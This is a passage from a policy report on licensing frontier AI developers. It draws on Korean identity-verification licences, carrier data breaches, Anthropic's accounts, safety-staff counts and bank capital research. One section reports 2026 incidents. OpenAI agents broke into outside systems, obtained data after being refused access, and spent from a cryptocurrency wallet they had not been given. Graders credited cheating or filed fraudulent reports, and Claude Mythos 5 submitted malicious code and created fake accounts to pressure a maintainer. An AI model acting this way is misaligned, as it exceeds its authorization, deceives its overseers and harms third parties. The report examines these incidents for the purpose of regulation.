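The facilities conditions are far more precise. The equipment must stand in a separate controlled area behind at least two entry checks, one of them biometric. There must be a duplicate network connection and at least 30 minutes of backup power, and the room should stay within two degrees of 18°C. The security plan covers intrusion prevention, complaints, emergencies and internal rules, among other matters. It is mostly a management requirement, though it also prescribes some technology, such as certified firewalls.

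### How examiners score an applicant

The marking scheme has 87 items, according to a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim (2026). An applicant must satisfy 21 key items, which concern the safety of the identification method itself, and 2 quantitative items, the capital and the eight staff. The other 64 items are together worth 1,000 points, and the applicant needs at least 800. An applicant that satisfies the 23 compulsory items but scores below 800 may be refused a licence or given one with conditions.

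| Condition | Kind of requirement | How examiners judge it |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion won of capital | Financial | Pass or fail |
| Eight technical staff | Staff and qualifications | Pass or fail |
| Adequate facilities | Facilities | 150 points |
| Security plan | Mostly management | 21 key items, pass or fail; 850 points for the rest |

According to KISA, a key item passes if two-thirds of the examiners present agree. To calculate the points, the commission drops the examiners' highest and lowest totals and averages the rest.

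So capital and staff can disqualify an applicant but can't improve its score, and a company with 800 engineers gets no more points for them than a company with eight. The score depends overwhelmingly on the security plan, and strength in one area can make up for an unrelated weakness. Preventing intrusions is worth 220 points, so an applicant could lose 200 of them and still reach 800 with perfect marks for everything else, including complaints handling and fire safety. An examiner is unlikely to award such a score, but the scheme permits it.

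The points system replaced a stricter one that required applicants to pass every item, so an otherwise good application could fail over a minor fault. The commission considered this a defect because the items differ so much in importance, according to KISA's training course *신규 본인확인기관 지정 심사 절차* (2023).

### The refusals of 2021

In March 2021, under the old rule, the commission refused applications from three of Korea's best-known internet companies: Naver, which runs the main search engine, Kakao, which runs the main messaging app, and Viva Republica, which runs the payments app Toss. Each had to improve on 17 of the 92 items then in force, according to Cha (2021), in *KCC*. Toss failed two items outright, on its facilities for issuing and managing identity credentials. Naver and Kakao each failed one, on whether an account belonged to a single identifiable person. Both let people register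 anonymously and attach a real name later, and a commissioner, citing experts, said that hackers could steal information between the two steps. The commission did not cite capital or the number of staff as a ground for any of the refusals.

Toss argued that its faults were minor and that it could fix them during the review. Joselgina's *Toss Designated as a New Identity Verification Agency* reports that the commission licensed Toss in August 2021, with no failed items and 12 improvements still to complete. On the same day, the commission refused Kookmin Bank over two items. Ten months later, under the points system, Kookmin Bank scored 923, the highest of four banks that passed together, according to Lee's *Banks Enter the Telecom Operators' Stronghold of Identity Verification Market*.

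It is hard to say whether the old rule shut out safe companies. Toss and Kookmin Bank may have been safe all along, or the refusals may have made them fix real faults. Both companies improved their results within a year, which is consistent with either explanation. The delay did harm either way, because the three mobile carriers then had a near-monopoly on identity verification, and each refusal protected it. Hackers first installed malware inside the largest carrier in August 2021, the same month the commission licensed Toss.

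### The breaches at the three carriers

SK Telecom, KT and LG U+ all held the licence throughout the events that follow. The commission designated them in January 2013, and KISA's February briefing, *본인확인기관 정기적합성심사 설명회* (2026), still listed them for annual review. The findings about the breaches come from a separate regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC).

The Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion Won* (2025) reports that hackers had access to SK Telecom's systems for almost four years. They installed malware on several servers in August 2021. In February 2022 the company confirmed they had reached its home subscriber server, the database used to decide whether a phone may join the network, but did not check for further malware or unusual traffic. On 18 April 2025 the hackers took data on 23.2 million users from that server, including the keys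 that authenticate SIM cards.

The faults were basic. SK Telecom stored usernames and passwords for its servers in unencrypted files, and anyone who reached the subscriber server could read personal data without a password. It kept 26 million SIM keys in plain text, though it knew that LG U+ had encrypted its keys since 2011 and KT since 2014. In November 2016 it installed an operating system with a flaw that had been the subject of a public alert a month earlier, and it did not patch the flaw until April 2025. The PIPC fined the company 134.8 billion won, about 17 times the minimum capital for the licence. SK Telecom has challenged the fine in court.

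The weak point at KT was the femtocell, a small base station that KT installs in homes and offices with poor reception. Hackers copied the credentials of lost KT femtocells into their own devices, and customers' phones connected to those devices, according to the PIPC (2026). The rogue stations had access to KT's network for nearly a year, until September 2025. The hackers used them to intercept payment codes sent by call or text, and charged about 240 million won to 368 customers. KT had made the credentials valid for ten years and accepted connections from foreign internet addresses. It noticed the problem only after customers complained about the charges.

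KT also hid a separate intrusion. It learned in March 2024 that malware had infected some of its servers but did not report it. In April 2025, during an investigation of another carrier's breach, KT deleted the logs of ten servers. It then told the PIPC that it had no data about infected servers, but forensic examiners found the deletions. Because logs were missing, the PIPC could not establish what the hackers had done on 38 machines that processed personal data. The PIPC fined KT 54 billion won for the femtocell failures and decided to accuse the company of obstruction.

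LG U+ lost the names and account details of employees and partner companies' staff. Before the PIPC could investigate, the company reinstalled the operating systems of some of the servers involved and decommissioned others. The PIPC referred the company to investigators for doing so.

Safe conduct includes prompt reporting and repair, and by that standard all three carriers did badly. KT and LG U+ impeded the PIPC's investigations, and SK Telecom paid a separate penalty for telling its customers late.

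### Whether the failures lay inside the licensed service

Failures in one service aren't fair evidence against a licence that covers another. A carrier must keep the systems and databases for its identity service separate from those for its other services, and examiners look mainly at the identity service's systems. According to KISA, they also inspect shared equipment that affects the service, such as firewalls, staff computers and the call centre.

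SK Telecom's subscriber server belongs to the mobile network, so the theft seems to have happened outside the licensed service. But in June 2022 the hackers also put malware in the company's Integrated Customer Authentication System, according to the PIPC findings quoted in TelecomTV's *SK Telecom fined, slammed by regulator over data breach*. That system's name suggests a link with identity checks, but the reported findings do not establish one.

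It is less clear whether KT's case involved the identity service. The intercepted codes authorized payments, and KT maintained that the PASS app had worked normally and that the hackers had abused only authentication by automated phone call. The Asia Business Daily's *Claims of Unauthorized PASS Authentication* reports that critics disputed this, and the same newspaper's *KT to Conduct Comprehensive Investigation* reports that KT's chief executive later agreed to check text-message and PASS payments as well. LG U+ lost data from a system that held staff accounts, and nothing connects that system to the identity service.

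Most of the failures were formally outside the licence, but they could still compromise the service it covered, because an identity code sent by text is only as safe as the network that carries it. Anyone who can read a customer's payment codes can read identity codes sent the same way, and a thief with a SIM key may be able to clone the card and receive the codes directly. The examiners apparently certified the service without examining the network it depended on. The PIPC found similar gaps in other safeguards. KT's security certification covered some of its IT services but not the telephone network, and SK Telecom's chief privacy officer had no real oversight of the infrastructure that leaked. A licence for a frontier developer could have the same gap if it covered the servers that customers use but not the research clusters where staff train and copy the weights.

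### What follows about capital and staff

The Korean record includes a case that is enough to disprove the claim that sufficient money and qualified people guarantee safe conduct. SK Telecom is a large company that could easily meet both conditions, yet it left a known flaw unpatched for eight and a half years. The faults also don't seem to result from a shortage of engineers, since both of its competitors had the means to encrypt their keys.

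The breaches can't show whether the minimums reduce the risk at all. Every licensee has the required 8 billion won and eight technical staff, so there are no licensees below the minimums to compare them with. Nobody can predict from driving licences which licensed drivers will crash either, but that doesn't make the driving test useless. The minimums may have kept out weaker companies that would have done worse. The 2021 refusals don't support this, because the applicants failed on other grounds, but some companies may never have applied because they lacked the money or staff, and the record wouldn't show them.

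The three carriers are also not a statistical sample. They attract attention because they failed, and there were 20 other licensees in 2026, mostly banks and other financial companies. Comparing licensed with unlicensed companies doesn't help much either. A leak at SK Telecom affected 23 million people, while one at Kakao, which the commission had refused a licence, affected about 65,000. That gap probably has more to do with carriers holding the data and running the networks that hackers most want to reach than with any effect of the licence.

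Reporting bias is the most serious problem in the Korean data. A researcher who compared licensees at the end of 2024 would have counted SK Telecom and KT as free of these intrusions, although hackers were inside both and each company already knew of an infection or intrusion on its servers. Outsiders learned of KT's infection only after the fraudulent payments led to an investigation of the company. The annual review has the same weakness because licensees submit their own scans for security flaws, and KISA found many cases in which the results differed from what inspectors saw on site. From 2026, examiners test two or three important servers themselves and compare their results with the licensee's.

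Keeping the licence is not much evidence of good conduct either. KISA's *본인확인기관 사후관리 절차 정기점검* (2023) explains that a licensee that no longer meets the criteria gets a warning the first time and a three-month suspension the second time. The regulator can reduce a suspension or revocation if it would seriously disrupt many users, which will nearly always be true for a mobile carrier.

Korea could run a better test than this with information it already collects. Examiners assess every licensee on the same 87 items each year, and 23 licensees over ten years would give 230 company-years. If the regulator also recorded how many technical staff each licensee had above the minimum of eight, researchers could compare staffing and item results with the incidents that the PIPC later uncovers. They would have to separate carriers from banks and allow for the number of users. The sample would still be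 small, but it would show differences among licensees that all passed.

The same data could be used to test whether a company's past breaches, which none of the 87 items covers, predict its later conduct. KISA's list of past leaks includes two at KT, one affecting 8.7 million customers in July 2012, six months before KT got its licence, and another affecting 12 million in March 2014. One company's history doesn't establish a general pattern, but past breaches may well be a better predictor than the number of engineers, and a regulator can check them about as easily.

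Korea's legislators have responded to the breaches mainly by raising penalties and giving security staff more authority. Amendments that took effect in September and October 2026 allow fines of up to 10% of a company's revenue for the worst data breaches, require the chief information security officer to rank as an executive, and require larger companies to hold a security certification, according to the law firm Hwawoo's *기타정책동향* (2026). KISA is also considering a three-year limit on identity verification licences. None of these changes raises the minimum of 8 billion won or eight staff.

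## What the money, staff and incidents of AI developers show so far

Korea's licence conditions would exclude no frontier developer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, took in more revenue every hour in the third quarter of 2026 than the 8 billion won of capital that Korea requires. Anyone setting a minimum for AI companies needs to know what those companies already have. Otherwise, the minimum may exclude nobody, or exclude companies by accident. Anthropic's finances are now public in some detail, but much less is public about any developer's safety staff, and most of what outsiders know about incidents comes from the developers themselves.

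### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic applied in October to sell shares on Nasdaq, which obliged it to publish its accounts. Investors can sue over false statements in such a filing, so it is better evidence than a press release. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) appeared on 26 October, and an amendment a week later added unaudited third-quarter results. Rijo (2026) reports the main results from both in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

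| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.3 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating loss | $0.7 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Net loss | $80.7 billion | $23.3 billion |

Anthropic's net losses mean very little, although they look alarming. The company had borrowed through convertible notes, which are debt that the lender can exchange for shares. When the shares rose in value, the notes did too, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's cash flow for the first half at plus $3.9 billion. Net losses would therefore have been a poor warning sign for a regulator, because they grew as investors became more enthusiastic.

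Operating results are a better measure of the business, which roughly broke even. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. It attributed the loss mainly to $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice and $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. It did not single out safety spending as a cause.

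Anthropic also has large financial reserves. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, puts its liquidity at the end of September at $146.6 billion, which includes an unused credit line and so overstates what the company owns. Its share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) had offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised about $64 billion at the top of that range.

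But Anthropic has committed to spend far more than it holds. Its purchase commitments and leases come to about $895 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and Rijo reports that they run over the next two decades. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) estimates $150 billion to $175 billion in computing payments outside that total. The stated commitments alone are about six times the September liquidity, and covering them would take 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. So the company has to keep growing, which in practice means releasing better models, and a capital figure alone would not show that pressure.

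Anthropic tells investors in a filing that delaying or restricting a release for more safety testing could hurt its competitive position, even though its owners have a lot to lose, which in theory should make them careful. Mowshowitz thinks the filing goes further and implies that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up AI development. In the November amendment, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, a threshold in its safety framework that brings extra precautions. Anthropic still faces competitive pressure despite its large reserves, although they presumably make a delay easier to survive.

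Anthropic also told investors in its IPO filing that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The same filing includes the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Companies list remote dangers in these documents partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the filing is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about insurance, because a company selling shares has no reason to make itself look uninsurable.

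### Counting safety staff

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveyed nine AI companies for the July edition of its safety index. It asked each for the approximate number of full-time technical staff on teams devoted mainly to safety research, counting each person once. Five companies returned the survey, and one gave a number. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported "10+" people, who work on product safety, such as preventing users from bypassing a model's restrictions. OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams or projects, and Anthropic and Meta named teams, but none of the three gave team sizes.

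Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), and that only about 16 remained. This was one former employee's estimate of one part of OpenAI's safety work, and it is more than two years old. It can't be compared with Z.ai's figure because the two describe different jobs. A staffing minimum would have the same problem, because a company that counts everybody who trains a model to refuse harmful requests could report a team several times larger than one that counts only researchers studying future risks.

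Information on budgets is no better. In the survey, OpenAI pointed to its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which has committed $25 billion to curing disease and making society resilient to AI. In March 2026 the foundation promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year, with AI resilience as a core focus. Some of that will pay for independent testing and basic safety research. These commitments don't show how much the company itself spends on checking its own models.

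In July 2023, OpenAI formed a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It pledged the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Jeremy Kahn then reported in *Fortune*, citing half a dozen people who knew the team's work, that it had never received anything close to a fifth and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

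OpenAI's four-year pledge does not end until July 2027, so the company could argue that it hasn't broken it. It could also dispute the amount, since a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023 would be a small share of what it uses today. The pledge had no defined total or yearly schedule, and nobody outside the company could check it. A licence condition on computing power for safety would need a defined total, a timetable and an inspector with access to the usage records.

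### What the safety index adds

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest recent comparison of developers. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and survey answers. Each reviewer decided how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on the US grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0.

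| Company | Overall grade | Score | Answer on technical safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Teams named, no number |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Teams named, no number |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | No answer in the published table |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | Teams named, no number |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 10+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | No survey returned |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | No survey returned |
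| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No survey returned |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | No survey returned |

The xAI row is the most useful one for somebody drafting a licence. The company belongs to SpaceX, which raised $75 billion when it went public in June, according to CBS News. The index found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. If that is right, a developer with access to enormous sums can choose not to spend them on safety. A staffing requirement might prevent that, but a capital requirement would not.

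The grades don't reliably measure safe conduct, though. Ten of the 37 indicators concern sharing information, including whether the company engaged with the institute's own survey, so a careful but secretive developer would score badly. The reviewers also considered information about safety teams and procedures when grading, so a correlation between bigger safety teams and better grades would partly reflect the reviewers' approval of such teams.

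Several of the index's criticisms concern authority, which headcounts don't measure. It recommends that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding the company's Safety Advisory Group, and says it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous limits. Anthropic created a trust to elect most of its board, with members who are supposed to bring expertise in AI safety among other fields. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body, and notes that the founders and employees can together overrule it.

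The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. The reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a wide range of tests and worked with outside testers. OpenAI's agents were misbehaving in June, and the company didn't yet know about much of it.

### The incidents of 2026

An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI afterwards set up a public page for cases of its agents doing things nobody had authorized. In early September Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). On 16 September OpenAI published six cases, the first under what *In transparency push, OpenAI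 discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes as a new disclosure framework. OpenAI was also introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026).

By mid-October the page listed 19 cases. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, found that most had happened in May or June and that OpenAI had taken months to discover or disclose them. In one that OpenAI rated critical, an internal model downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first refused it access. In another case, OpenAI noticed in September that on 26 June a model had come across a cryptocurrency wallet the testers had not given it and made a payment to finish its task.

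Both models wrote out their reasoning as they worked, including questions about whether they should go ahead, so OpenAI's own records contained the evidence in plain English. In the hospital case, a second model that graded the first one's work marked some of the responses as correct. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, has argued that such grading makes the problem worse, because a model that gets credit for undetected cheating learns to cheat again. In the most recent case on the list, from 6 October, a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its own.

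In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A delay of about three months falls short of safe conduct even if the breach did little damage. OpenAI had said in its survey answers that no written policy required it to tell any outside body when testing showed that a model exceeded the company's own limit for unacceptable risk. Reporting a test result is different from reporting a breach, but the answer suggests that telling governments was not yet routine.

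Anthropic's best-documented incident came to light because a government body was running the test. In July the UK AI Security Institute was testing Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent. Anthropic published its own assessment in October and called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

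In the last case, the checks worked before release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it after alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in those tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relays the Wall Street Journal's account that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorized tasks.

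### Whether capacity failed or found the failures

This evidence could mean that money and staff do not prevent serious failures. OpenAI had several safety teams and some of the best testing in the industry, yet its agents got into other people's systems for months before anyone at the company noticed. It could also mean that only a capable company would have found these cases at all. Z.ai and Mistral have published no comparable list, but that is little reason to think their agents never misbehave.

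The number of incidents a company publishes equals the number of tasks its agents carry out, multiplied by the failure rate per task, the share of failures the company detects, and the share of those it discloses. Suppose companies A and B both disclose every failure they detect. A runs 10 million tasks a month, has one serious failure per million, and detects 80% of them, so it publishes eight incidents. B runs 1 million tasks, has five serious failures per million, and detects 20% of them, so it publishes one. B publishes one-eighth as many incidents as A even though its failure rate is five times as high. These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

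Testing can also cause incidents directly. The UK institute's incident happened because somebody was looking for dangerous behaviour, and some of OpenAI's happened during tests. A developer that tested less would have had fewer such incidents, at least until it released the model.

Data on more companies would help, but not by much. If two of the five biggest American developers had serious incidents, there would be a one in ten chance that they were also the two with the largest safety teams by luck alone. Even if the match weren't luck, the companies with the most safety staff probably also run the most agents and publish the most about them, and five companies are too few to separate those effects.

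The dates are a little more informative than the totals. OpenAI took more than two months to notice the cryptocurrency payment of 26 June, but it discovered and published the case of 6 October within about ten days. The faster discovery may reflect improvement, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because a list published in mid-October could include an October incident only if OpenAI had found it quickly. Any that OpenAI had not yet noticed would be missing.

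OpenAI's description of its repairs is the best clue to what went wrong. It had told the Future of Life Institute that it was already monitoring its standard internal coding agents, with a powerful model reading everything they did. After the incidents it extended monitoring to all of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation, and blocked models from the live internet during both. So it apparently had the people and technology to monitor its agents but had not monitored them everywhere they ran. The Korean carriers' licence had the same kind of gap. Requiring OpenAI to employ more safety staff would not have closed its gap unless those staff also had to cover training and testing.

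OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra fits the more favourable reading better. A company without competent testers would probably have released the model, and one whose testers had no influence might have done so too. But this is a single case, and OpenAI sets its own standards, so outsiders can't tell how bad a model has to be before the company holds it back.

A regulator could learn much more from records that developers could start keeping now. The most useful would be how many tasks their agents run, when each incident happened, when it was discovered, and whether the company or an outsider discovered it. If developers also counted staff under the same definition, a regulator could see whether a developer that enlarges its safety team finds problems sooner and whether the same kind of failure recurs after it is fixed.

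## Setting a capital requirement

A company can't lose more than it owns. If it has $1 billion and causes an accident that does $10 billion of damage, its owners lose the $1 billion and the victims bear the rest. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because its victims can't collect everything a court awards them. The economic argument for a capital requirement is that judgment-proof companies take too little care, and economists have worked out fairly precisely when this happens. Frontier developers fit that theory badly in some respects, and the best evidence about capital comes from banks, whose losses fall on different people than an AI developer's would.

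### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the utility can lose only $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that does more harm than good on average, and then spend too little on running it safely.

In the model, a company spends x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. An accident does harm h, and the company has assets y. Society does best when x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm, is as small as possible. The company instead minimizes

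x + p(x) · min(y, h)

where min(y, h) is the smaller of its assets and the harm. If the company could pay for all the harm, the two sums are identical. If it couldn't, it ignores every dollar of harm above y.

Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of harm, and a $50 million safeguard would cut its probability from 2% to 1%. The safeguard reduces expected harm by $100 million, twice what it costs. But a company with $1 billion can lose no more than that, so the safeguard saves it only $10 million in expected losses, and the company skips it. The company would buy the safeguard only if it had at least $5 billion at stake.

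| Cost of care plus expected loss | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $200 million | $150 million |
| Company with $1 billion | $20 million | $60 million |
| Company with $5 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Company with $10 billion | $200 million | $150 million |

The smallest company may also take on work that nobody should do. An activity that would earn $100 million isn't worth doing if its safeguards and expected harm total $150 million. But a company with $1 billion counts only $20 million of expected losses, so it goes ahead.

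A capital minimum could help by keeping such companies out or by making their owners put in more money. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem* (Shavell, 2005) mainly analyses the first effect. In that model, the minimum only excludes the parties with the least to lose, including some whose work would have done more good than harm, and makes nobody more careful. The best minimum in the model is always lower than the possible harm, because a company that could pay for nearly all the harm already behaves nearly as well as one that could pay for all of it. The 1986 article gives the example of a chemical plant that could do several million dollars of damage but whose expected damage is about $100,000. A $2 million minimum would wastefully exclude owners who would have been willing to pay the $100,000.

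Companies can often raise more capital to meet a minimum requirement, which makes the requirement less wasteful and, Shavell adds, justifies setting it higher. If the owners of the $1 billion company put in another $4 billion to qualify, the company has enough to lose that the safeguard becomes worth buying.

### What the model assumes

The most important assumption is that the company will certainly have to pay for the harm it does. But victims may be unable to prove what caused their losses, or the law may not make the developer responsible for what a customer did with its model. If the company expects to pay only some of the time, the stake it needs before it will buy the safeguard is the $50 million cost divided by the one-point cut in probability, and divided again by the chance of having to pay.

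| Chance of having to pay | Stake needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | $5 billion |
| 80% | $6.25 billion |
| 50% | $10 billion |
| 40% | No amount is enough |

At a 40% chance of having to pay, the sum comes to $12.5 billion, but the company can't owe more than the $10 billion of harm it caused unless courts add punitive damages. So if the chance is below 50%, no capital requirement would lead the company to buy this safeguard.

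The example also assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Under a negligence rule, a company that took proper care owes nothing. Buying the safeguard would then remove its whole 2% risk of having to pay, so it would need only $2.5 billion at stake. Shavell points out that negligence gives judgment-proof companies a stronger incentive to take care, but only if courts can work out what proper care would have been, which may be hard for a technology that changes every few months.

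In Shavell's model, care makes accidents less likely but doesn't reduce the harm they cause. *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals When Harm Is Endogenous* (Kim and Koh, 2019) studies the opposite case, in which care limits the size of the harm, and finds that the best policy can be to ban judgment-proof parties completely. Much AI safety work limits harm in this way. For example, monitoring an AI agent may not prevent it from breaking into a system, but it can stop the agent after one break-in instead of fifty.

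The regulator must also be able to see a company's assets, and the company must not be able to hide them. Some New York taxi owners borrowed against their medallions, the valuable permits to run a cab, even after courts had found them liable for accidents. A frontier developer could similarly put its riskiest training runs into a subsidiary with few assets.

### How bank capital rules work

A bank's capital is the difference between what the bank owns and what it owes. A bank with $100 million of loans and bonds and $96 million of deposits and other debts has $4 million of capital. If $3 million of its loans go bad, the owners lose $3 million and the depositors lose nothing. If $5 million go bad, the bank is insolvent.

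Regulators measure capital against the size of the bank in two ways. The leverage ratio is capital divided by total assets, which for this bank is 4%. The risk-weighted ratio is capital divided by risk-weighted assets, in which safer assets count for less. Suppose the bank has $40 million of government bonds with a weight of zero, $40 million of mortgages with a weight of 50%, and $20 million of business loans with a weight of 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are $40 million, and its ratio is 10%. The international standard, Basel III, sets a minimum of 3% for the leverage ratio and 8% for total capital against risk-weighted assets, plus further buffers.

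A risk weight that is too low can make a weak bank look strong. If the mortgages were really as risky as the business loans, the second ratio would be 6.7% and the bank would fail the test. According to Mayes and Stremmel's *The Effectiveness of Capital Adequacy Measures in Predicting Bank Distress* (2014), the British mortgage lender Northern Rock complied fully with the risk-weighted rules shortly before it collapsed, though its leverage ratio would not have met the Basel III standard.

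Mayes and Stremmel compared the simple leverage ratio with risk-weighted ratios in quarterly data on insured American banks from 1992 to 2012. The leverage ratio predicted distress a little better, and its advantage was larger for more complex banks. They also cite evidence that fragile banks manipulate their risk-weighted figures. But Hogan, Meredith and Pan (2013), in *Evaluating Risk-Based Capital Regulation*, call the evidence mixed and note that a 1991 study by Avery and Berger found risk-based ratios to be an improvement.

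A simple capital measure is a better model for an AI licence than a risk-weighted one. Bank regulators can estimate risk weights from records of millions of loans, and they still get some weights wrong. Nobody has comparable records for training runs, so the weights would be open to argument, and developers would probably argue for low ones.

### Capital and bank failures

People who say that capital makes banks safer may mean that banks with more capital fail less often, that their failures do less damage, or that capital makes bankers behave better. The third claim matters most for an AI licence, but the evidence for it is by far the weakest.

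Banks with more capital fail less often, but the effect is modest. The Federal Reserve's *The Empirical Relationship Between the Tier 1 Leverage Ratio and Community Bank Failures* (2025) covers 7,184 small American banks, of which 389 failed between 2008 and 2012. An extra percentage point on the leverage ratio at the end of 2007 lowered a bank's yearly chance of failing by 0.05 to 0.08 percentage points, from an average of about 1.5%. Among riskier banks, it lowered the chance by 0.28 points, from 5.6%. Loan quality was a stronger predictor. An extra percentage point of loans in or near default raised the yearly chance of failure by about 0.3 points.

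The Federal Reserve model, which used 14 financial measures, classified 95% of the banks correctly, but someone who predicted that no bank would fail would have been right almost as often. The model identified only 12% to 22% of the banks that failed.

The benefit of capital also depends on a company's size. In *How Does Capital Affect Bank Performance During Financial Crises?*, Berger and Bouwman (2011) studied American banks over a quarter century that included, by their count, two banking crises and three market crises. Capital helped small banks survive at all times, but it helped medium and large ones mainly during banking crises. If the same holds outside banking, a capital minimum would help the biggest companies least in ordinary years.

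*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) has the longest record, with accounts for 37,361 American banks between 1863 and 2024, of which 5,120 failed. Published accounts predict failure very well. For banks since 1959, a forecaster who accepts false alarms for about 10% of the survivors would catch 92% of the banks that fail within a year. But the main warning sign in the modern data is low income relative to assets, rather than a low capital ratio. Heavy reliance on expensive borrowing is another warning sign.

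Even this accuracy has limits for a licensing authority. Only about 34 banks in 10,000 failed each year, so the forecaster would flag roughly 1,000 sound banks to catch 31 failing ones. It would work well for choosing which banks to inspect but very poorly for choosing which to close.

Correia and colleagues also found that banks lose capital before they fail. As loans went bad, the ratio of capital to assets in failing banks fell by 8 percentage points. A company's capital when it applies for a licence is therefore a poor guide to its condition some years later.

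### Crises and conduct

Capital seems to do more to limit the damage from a crisis than to prevent one. *Bank Capital Redux* (Jordà, Richter and colleagues, 2017) uses bank balance sheets from 17 rich countries between 1870 and 2015. Capital varied widely over that period, with the average falling from around 30% of assets to less than 10%. The paper found no sign that countries with more bank capital had fewer crises. If anything, an extra two percentage points of capital went with a crisis risk about a third of a percentage point higher, compared with a baseline of roughly 5% of years in which a crisis began.

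That doesn't mean that capital causes crises, since banks that take more risks may choose, or be told, to hold more of it. But Jordà and colleagues still found no protective effect after allowing for house prices, economic conditions and how risky investors thought the banks were.

The recoveries were very different, however. Five years after a recession that came with a financial crisis, income per person was lower than after an ordinary recession, by about 3% if the banks had started with above-average capital and about 9% if they had started with below-average capital. Better-capitalized banks also resumed lending sooner, which may explain the gap.

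None of this is direct evidence about conduct. Two banks could make the same reckless loans and lose $5 million each. If one had $8 million of capital and the other had $4 million, only the first would survive. Capital would predict failure perfectly, even though both banks behaved equally badly. To learn whether capital improves conduct, researchers have to look at the risks banks take rather than at which banks survive.

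In Jordà and colleagues' survey of earlier work, some researchers find that banks with little capital gamble more, as the judgment-proof model predicts, while others find little sign of it. Research on Spain found that higher regulatory buffers increased risk-taking during the boom of the early 2000s. This may be because many banks aim for a fixed return on their owners' money. A bank that has to hold twice the capital needs twice the profit to hit the same target, so it may turn to riskier loans, which pay more.

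Jordà and colleagues favour another explanation for why capital doesn't prevent crises, which is that bankers in a boom don't realize how much risk they are taking. Owners with a fortune at stake are careful only about dangers they believe in. This applies to AI at least as much as to mortgages. If executives think a catastrophe is practically impossible, having more assets at stake will hardly make them more careful.

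### From banks to AI developers

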